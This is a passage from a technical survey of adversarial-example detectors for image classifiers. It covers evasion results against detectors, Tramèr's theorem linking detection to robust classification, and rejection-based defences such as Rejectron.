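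Metzen and colleagues argued that attackers may not have access to the detector, because a system often has to show users its classifier's predictions but can keep the detector's output private. Carlini and Wagner tested this case by letting the attacker train a substitute detector on separate data. Examples that fooled the substitute for Metzen and colleagues' detector also fooled the real one 84% of the time. High-confidence examples, whose changes were 28% larger, fooled it 98% of the time. Against the kernel density detector, an attacker with only 5% of the training data did as well as one who knew the whole detector.

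Hiding the classifier as well as the detector makes attacks harder. On MNIST, attacks made on a substitute classifier needed an average change of 5.1, compared with 2.05 for direct attacks. Adding a class for adversarial examples raised the 5.1 only to 5.3, and 98% of the attacks still succeeded. Most of the benefit therefore came from hiding the classifier, which a defender could do without a detector.

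### Training against informed attacks

Metzen and colleagues also trained a detector against informed attackers, whose attacks changed as the detector did. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of one step on the 0–255 pixel scale. Their ordinary detector did little better than chance against some informed attacks that also cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%. The detector trained against informed attackers stayed above 70% accuracy however the attacker balanced fooling the classifier with fooling the detector.

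Carlini and Wagner attacked a detector trained in the ordinary way, so their result does not directly refute the one for the hardened detector. But the hardened detector was tested against only one family of attacks, with a very small budget. An accuracy of 70% would also be far too low where attacks are rare, because a detector that made both kinds of error at the same rate would flag 30% of clean images.

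*Learning to Verify*, from November 2026, provides a broader test of the same idea. The second copy of the classifier, called the verifier, learns to recover the correct class of attacked images. The detection score is

1 − (the verifier's probability for the class that the classifier predicted).

If the classifier predicts "cat" and the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.8. Each class has its own threshold, set to flag about 5% of clean images.

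Vashagh and Razavi-Far also use "activation signatures" in training. For each class, they select up to 256 activations that best distinguish genuine members from adversarial examples aimed at that class. Some of the training attacks then imitate a genuine member's signature, which is meant to make them harder to recognise. The finished detector does not use the signatures.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained the system three times on each of three datasets. Each test used 1,000 adversarial examples that had made the classifier predict a class chosen in advance, and the attackers knew the verifier. The researchers checked that every example stayed within its perturbation budget. The table gives average results for projected gradient descent, the L∞ attack used in training, and for an L2 attack that the verifier had not been trained on. Two other L∞ attacks gave nearly the same results as projected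 gradient descent.

| Dataset | Attack | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives | Attacks that passed at about 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 79.1% | 21.5% | 57.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 64.5% | 1.4% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | L∞ | 80.8% | 24.8% | 56.9% |
| SVHN | L2 | 71.5% | 1.6% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | L∞ | 79.9% | 29.0% | 51.3% |
| STL-10 | L2 | 87.9% | 47.2% | 37.6% |

Against L∞ attacks, the verifier did far better than four simpler detectors, including a version of the Mahalanobis distance and a logistic classifier trained on activations. Those detectors missed between 97% and 100% of direct attacks. But the verifier still missed more than half of the L∞ attacks. If one input in 10,000 were adversarial, only about one in 1,300 of its alarms on CIFAR-10 would be real.

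The better L2 result on STL-10 may be due to image size. STL-10 images are 96 pixels on a side. At that size, an L∞ change of 8/255 can reach an L2 distance of 5.2, above the L2 attack's budget of 3.0. On the smaller images of the other two datasets, the L2 attack had the larger budget.

Removing the signatures improved detection of the L∞ attack on CIFAR-10. The AUC rose from 79.1% to 83.2%, and fewer attacks passed. However, the signatures made the verifier more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images. Training against informed attacks mattered much more than the signatures, since the AUC fell to about 1% without it. The effective part of the system was therefore a second network trained to classify attacked images correctly.

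## Why detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Florian Tramèr proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection and robust classification are linked for every detector, not only for the verifier in *Learning to Verify*. Anyone with a system that withstands changes up to ε by detecting them can use it to build a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2 without rejecting any inputs.

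### Robust error with and without rejection

Take a clean input x with true class y, and let d be a distance. A classifier f fails on x if

f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The robust risk of f at ε is the share of inputs on which f fails. This includes inputs that f misclassifies without any perturbation, because x lies within ε of itself.

Tramèr treats a classifier and its detector as one system g, which either assigns a class to an input or rejects it. The system fails on x if it rejects or misclassifies x itself, or if it accepts some x′ within ε of x and gives it a wrong class. It may reject altered inputs freely, but rejecting a clean one counts as a failure because otherwise a system that rejected everything would never fail. The robust risk with detection is the share of inputs on which g fails, and robust accuracy is one minus this risk.

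### Turning a detector into a classifier

The new classifier first runs g on the input x̂ and returns g's class unless g rejects x̂. In that case, it searches all points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that g accepts, and returns g's class for that point. If it finds none, it guesses.

Suppose that g succeeds on x at distance ε, and that an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to x̂. If g accepts x̂, its class is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If g rejects x̂, the search must find something, since x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and g accepts x. The search may stop at a different accepted point x′, but by the triangle inequality

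d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So g also gives x′ the correct class. On any input where g succeeds at ε, the new classifier is therefore correct under every change up to ε/2, so its robust risk at ε/2 is no higher than g's robust risk with detection at ε.

For example, let the inputs lie on a line, with one class at 0, the other at 1.2, and ε = 1. The system g accepts only inputs within 0.1 of a clean one. If an attacker moves an input from 0 to 0.5, g rejects it. The search covers everything from 0 to 1, where g accepts only the inputs from 0 to 0.1, so the classifier returns the right class. If the attacker moves the input from 0 to 0.6, the search reaches both 0.1 and 1.1 and may return either class. No classifier could do better at 0.6, because it is equally far from both classes.

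The same argument appears in error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because two flips never turn one valid message into the other. But the receiver can correct only one, by choosing the closest valid message (001 becomes 000). A clean image corresponds to a valid message and an adversarial example to a corrupted one.

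The search is the obstacle for images because a change of up to 4/255 allows up to nine values for each of the 3,072 numbers in an 8-bit CIFAR-10 image, or about 10²⁹³¹ candidates. A gradient search might miss the ones the detector accepts.

### Turning a classifier into a detector

The theorem also has a converse, which uses a classifier f to build a new system. The system accepts an input only if f gives the same class to every point within ε/2 of it. If f is robust at ε/2 on a clean input x, the system therefore accepts x.

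If an attacker moves x by up to ε to x̂, the midpoint between them is within ε/2 of both. Since f is robust at x, it gives the midpoint the correct class. If the system accepts x̂, f gives x̂ the same class as the midpoint, so f classifies x̂ correctly too. The system therefore rejects any x̂ that f misclassifies.

This direction lowers clean accuracy. The system rejects or misclassifies every clean image on which f isn't robust, so its accuracy on clean images equals f's robust accuracy at ε/2.

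Tramèr points out that Wong and Kolter's detection rule is an efficient approximation of this construction that uses convex bounds instead of the exhaustive check.

The midpoint argument also doubles the radius of the rule's guarantee. If the rule checks a radius of ε and accepts a correctly classified clean image, it flags every adversarial example within 2ε of that image, because the regions it checks around the two images meet at the midpoint. The robustly trained MNIST network was provably robust within 0.1 on 94.18% of the test digits, so the rule flags every adversarial example within 0.2 of those digits.

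### Why a slow classifier matters

The classifier in the theorem is too slow to run, but it needs no more training data than the detector because the construction only adds a search for each input to the already trained system. A claim about a detector is therefore also a claim about a slow classifier trained on the same data.

Suppose a paper reports a CIFAR-10 detector with a robust accuracy of 90% at 8/255. By the theorem, this detector yields a classifier with a robust accuracy of 90% at 4/255. The best classifier that Tramèr could cite, trained without external data, reached about 79%. If the reported result were correct, it would imply a breakthrough in robust classification, so an error in the detector's evaluation is more likely.

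Classifiers have improved since then. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% accuracy against perturbations of 8/255 and 95.76% on clean images. The best result on the public leaderboard RobustBench is 73.71%. The model that scored 75.28% in Bunzel's comparison falls to 73.10% on RobustBench under a further attack.

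At 4/255, the accuracy of Wu and colleagues' network must lie between 74.97% and 95.76%. It is probably a little above the midpoint of 85%, since robust accuracy tends to fall faster as the perturbation grows. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 would therefore still imply a record, but probably by a few points instead of eleven.

### Data and computing

The argument is weak if a slow classifier could easily be much more robust than a fast one. Tramèr gives two reasons to think that robustness is limited more by data than by computation. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for one artificial task, a robust classifier needs more data than an ordinary one, however much computation it uses. Adversarial training can also reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so networks can fit the examples they have but fail on new ones.

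Wu and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 images had 56.9% accuracy under projected gradient descent at 8/255. The same network reached 73.8% when a generative model supplied 90% of the training images. In a separate comparison, using a larger network and five times as many passes through the data made training take roughly 16 times as long, but raised accuracy under a stronger set of attacks only from 71.3% to 75.0%.

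Bhardwaj and Kailkhura (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, likewise found that extra compute helps adversarial training less than standard training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* predicts that robust accuracy against perturbations of size 8/255 will rise slowly and level off near 90%, which is also about human accuracy. Even with unlimited CIFAR-10 images, matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs.

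This evidence concerns computation during training, while the classifier in the theorem does its extra computation when an input arrives. Generated images also make it harder to separate computation from data, since a generative model uses computation to produce more data. The premise that computation can't replace data is therefore plausible but unproved.

### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check the results of 14 detectors. The papers on these detectors rarely reported robust risk with detection, but this risk can't exceed the sum of the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error. For JTLA on CIFAR-10, these were 20%, 19% and 5%, so its implied robust accuracy was at least 56%. The table compares seven such results with the robust accuracy of the best classifier at half the perturbation budget.

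| Detector | Dataset and budget | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| JTLA | MNIST, L2 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| JTLA | CIFAR-10, L2 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Density and dropout | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10, L∞ 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, L∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

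The results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far more robust than any known one. JTLA's result on MNIST cannot hold against all attacks, because its L2 budget of 8.9 exceeds the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of another class. An attacker could submit a genuine digit of that other class.

Most of the inventors had tested their detectors against only a few fixed attacks. Their figures may be accurate for those attacks, in which case they imply nothing about classifiers. The check shows only that the figures are not believable as measures of robustness to every attack within the budget.

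Passing the check is not evidence of robustness either. Roth and colleagues' detector was one of the two that passed, because its implied robust accuracy of 66% was below the 79% that classifiers had already reached, but an informed attack later evaded it every time.

Certified systems provide a cleaner comparison, because a proof covers every attack of a given size, including strong ones that testing might miss. Sheikholeslami and colleagues' network with a reject option had a certified robust accuracy of 37% at 8/255, and the best certified classifier had 39% at 4/255. The network with a reject option had 32% at 16/255, and the best classifier had 33% at 8/255. These figures match closely, but there are only two pairs of them. Tramèr also warns that the theorem is less informative about certified systems, because extra computation clearly helps there. A slow enough verifier could certify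 every image on which a network is robust.

The converse gives a newer benchmark for certified detectors. The CIFAR-10 classifier in the 2026 verification competition had a certified accuracy of 35.49% at 8/255. Used as a detector, it would have the same certified accuracy at 16/255, which is higher than the 32% for Sheikholeslami and colleagues' detector. However, checking one image could take many minutes.

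### What the theorem leaves open

Robust risk counts an input as a failure if any harmful change to it exists, whether or not a real attacker could find that change. A detector can therefore be useful without being robust in this sense if attackers don't know how it works or can submit only a few inputs. It may also recognise the output of one known attack program very reliably, even though the search in the proof could still find misclassified points that the detector accepts and the program would never produce.

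The proof also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Adversarial patches, which work like stickers on part of an image, have no such distance. Researchers measure a patch by the number of adjacent pixels it covers, and two small patches in opposite corners don't combine into one larger patch. Nor does the proof cover attackers who may submit any image, because it relies on halving a limit on the size of the attacker's changes, and these attackers have no such limit.

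Even within a budget, a detector may be much faster than any equally robust classifier. Cryptographers have constructed artificial tasks for which no efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier, and the theorem doesn't rule out efficient detectors for these tasks. But limits on robust classifiers that hold regardless of computing power also imply limits on detectors. If every accurate classifier for some task has a robust risk of at least β at ε, then every equally accurate detector has a robust risk with detection of at least β at 2ε.

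Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, studied defenders and attackers with limited resources. For classification, they again found that detecting attacks is equivalent to answering correctly despite them. For generative tasks, where many outputs may be acceptable, the equivalence fails, and detection is harder. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, they constructed a task on which a defender can produce acceptable outputs under attack but can't detect the attacks.

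The October 2026 revision of *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves, also under cryptographic assumptions, that a defence that computes more after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than every defence that publishes a fixed model. This weakens the argument for dismissing a detector on the grounds that it implies a robust but slow classifier, although the proof doesn't show that image classifiers would gain much.

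### The price of rejecting small changes

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) objects that robust risk with detection doesn't count rejecting a barely altered image as an error. If a self-driving car's system rejects a slightly dirty speed-limit sign, a person may have to take over. One earlier defence rejected only 1.82% of clean MNIST digits and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.4. But for 99.3% of the digits, it rejected at least one version altered by 0.02 or less.

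Chen and colleagues therefore count rejection as an error if the change is at most αε, where α is between 0 and 1. For two classes, they start with any classifier f and reject inputs within δε of its decision boundary. The resulting error is at most f's robust risk at

max(α + δ, 1 − δ) · ε.

With α = 0 and δ = 1/2, this bound is f's robust risk at ε/2, the same result as Tramèr's converse. With α = 1/2, the best choice is δ = 1/4, which gives the robust risk at 3ε/4. With α = 1, rejection has no guaranteed benefit. No method can improve on this bound for all data and classifiers, so the advantage of detection shrinks steadily as more rejections count as errors.

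They also built a practical version that uses projected gradient descent to search for a nearby point with a different class. With perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it failed on 42.9% of images, compared with 50.0% for the best alternative. Its failure rate was the same when rejecting an image perturbed by up to a tenth of that budget also counted as an error. Because the check relies on an attack, it does not certify robustness.

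### A guarantee for arbitrary test inputs

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove that a system with a reject option can make few errors even if the attacker may submit any input. The defender has n labelled training examples and sees all n unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to reject. The attacker knows the classifier and the algorithm and may replace any test input.

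The theorem also assumes that some function in a known class C labels every input correctly, in both training and test data. This class must be simple, as measured by its VC dimension d, the largest number of points that functions in C can label in every possible way. Intervals on a line have d = 2, because they can label two points in every possible way, but no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one.

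The Rejectron algorithm first fits a function h from a class C to the training data. It then looks for another function in C that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It rejects every test input on which the two disagree and repeats the search. It stops when no such function disagrees with h on more than a fraction τ of the remaining test inputs.

Suppose the training examples between 2 and 5 are positive, and those below 1 or above 8 are negative. Rejectron fits the interval from 2 to 5. An attacker submits a thousand copies of the number 6. The interval from 2 to 7 also fits the training data but labels 6 as positive, so Rejectron rejects those inputs. It might accept a single 6, which could cause only one error.

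The proof that few errors remain is short. The true function agrees with h on the training data. If h still misclassified more than a share τ of the test inputs, the true function would disagree with it on those inputs, and the algorithm would not have stopped. False alarms are rare because Rejectron never rejects a training example, and unaltered test inputs come from the same source. With probability at least 1 − p, the share of errors and the share of genuine test inputs that Rejectron would reject are each at most

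τ = √((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/p).

For intervals, 100,000 training examples and as many test inputs give τ ≈ 2.7% at p = 1%. Large neural networks can have VC dimensions in the millions, and with d = 1,000,000, even ten billion training examples and ten billion test inputs give a bound of about 8%. If the best function in C has an error rate of η instead of zero, no algorithm can guarantee a combined rate of errors and false rejections much below √η, which is roughly 10% when η is 1%.

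The system needs both the ability to reject inputs and access to the test inputs. Without rejection, it has to guess on inputs that the training data gives no information about. If it fixes its rejection rule before seeing the test inputs, an attacker who finds one input that it accepts and misclassifies can submit that input n times.

This result is compatible with Tramèr's theorem because Rejectron's decision on one input depends on the whole batch. The search in Tramèr's proof queries the detector at points outside the batch, which Rejectron's guarantee doesn't cover. The guarantee limits the share of errors in a batch, whereas robust risk counts an image as a failure if any input within ε of it is accepted and misclassified. Rejectron is also allowed to reject every altered input, so it doesn't have to recover the correct class.

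Rejectron's guarantee has not led to a strong defence for deep networks. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) attacked a version of it on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, and its robust accuracy fell to 14.5%. They then combined the two theories in a method that also trains on the unlabelled test inputs and rejects any input close to the decision boundary. Ordinary adversarial training gave a robust accuracy of 44.8%, adding rejection gave 63.4%, and the full method gave 73.9%. The best ordinary classifier they cite reached 66.6%, and the ceiling one would expect from Tramèr's theorem is 79%. But the defender has to retrain the network for each new batch of inputs.
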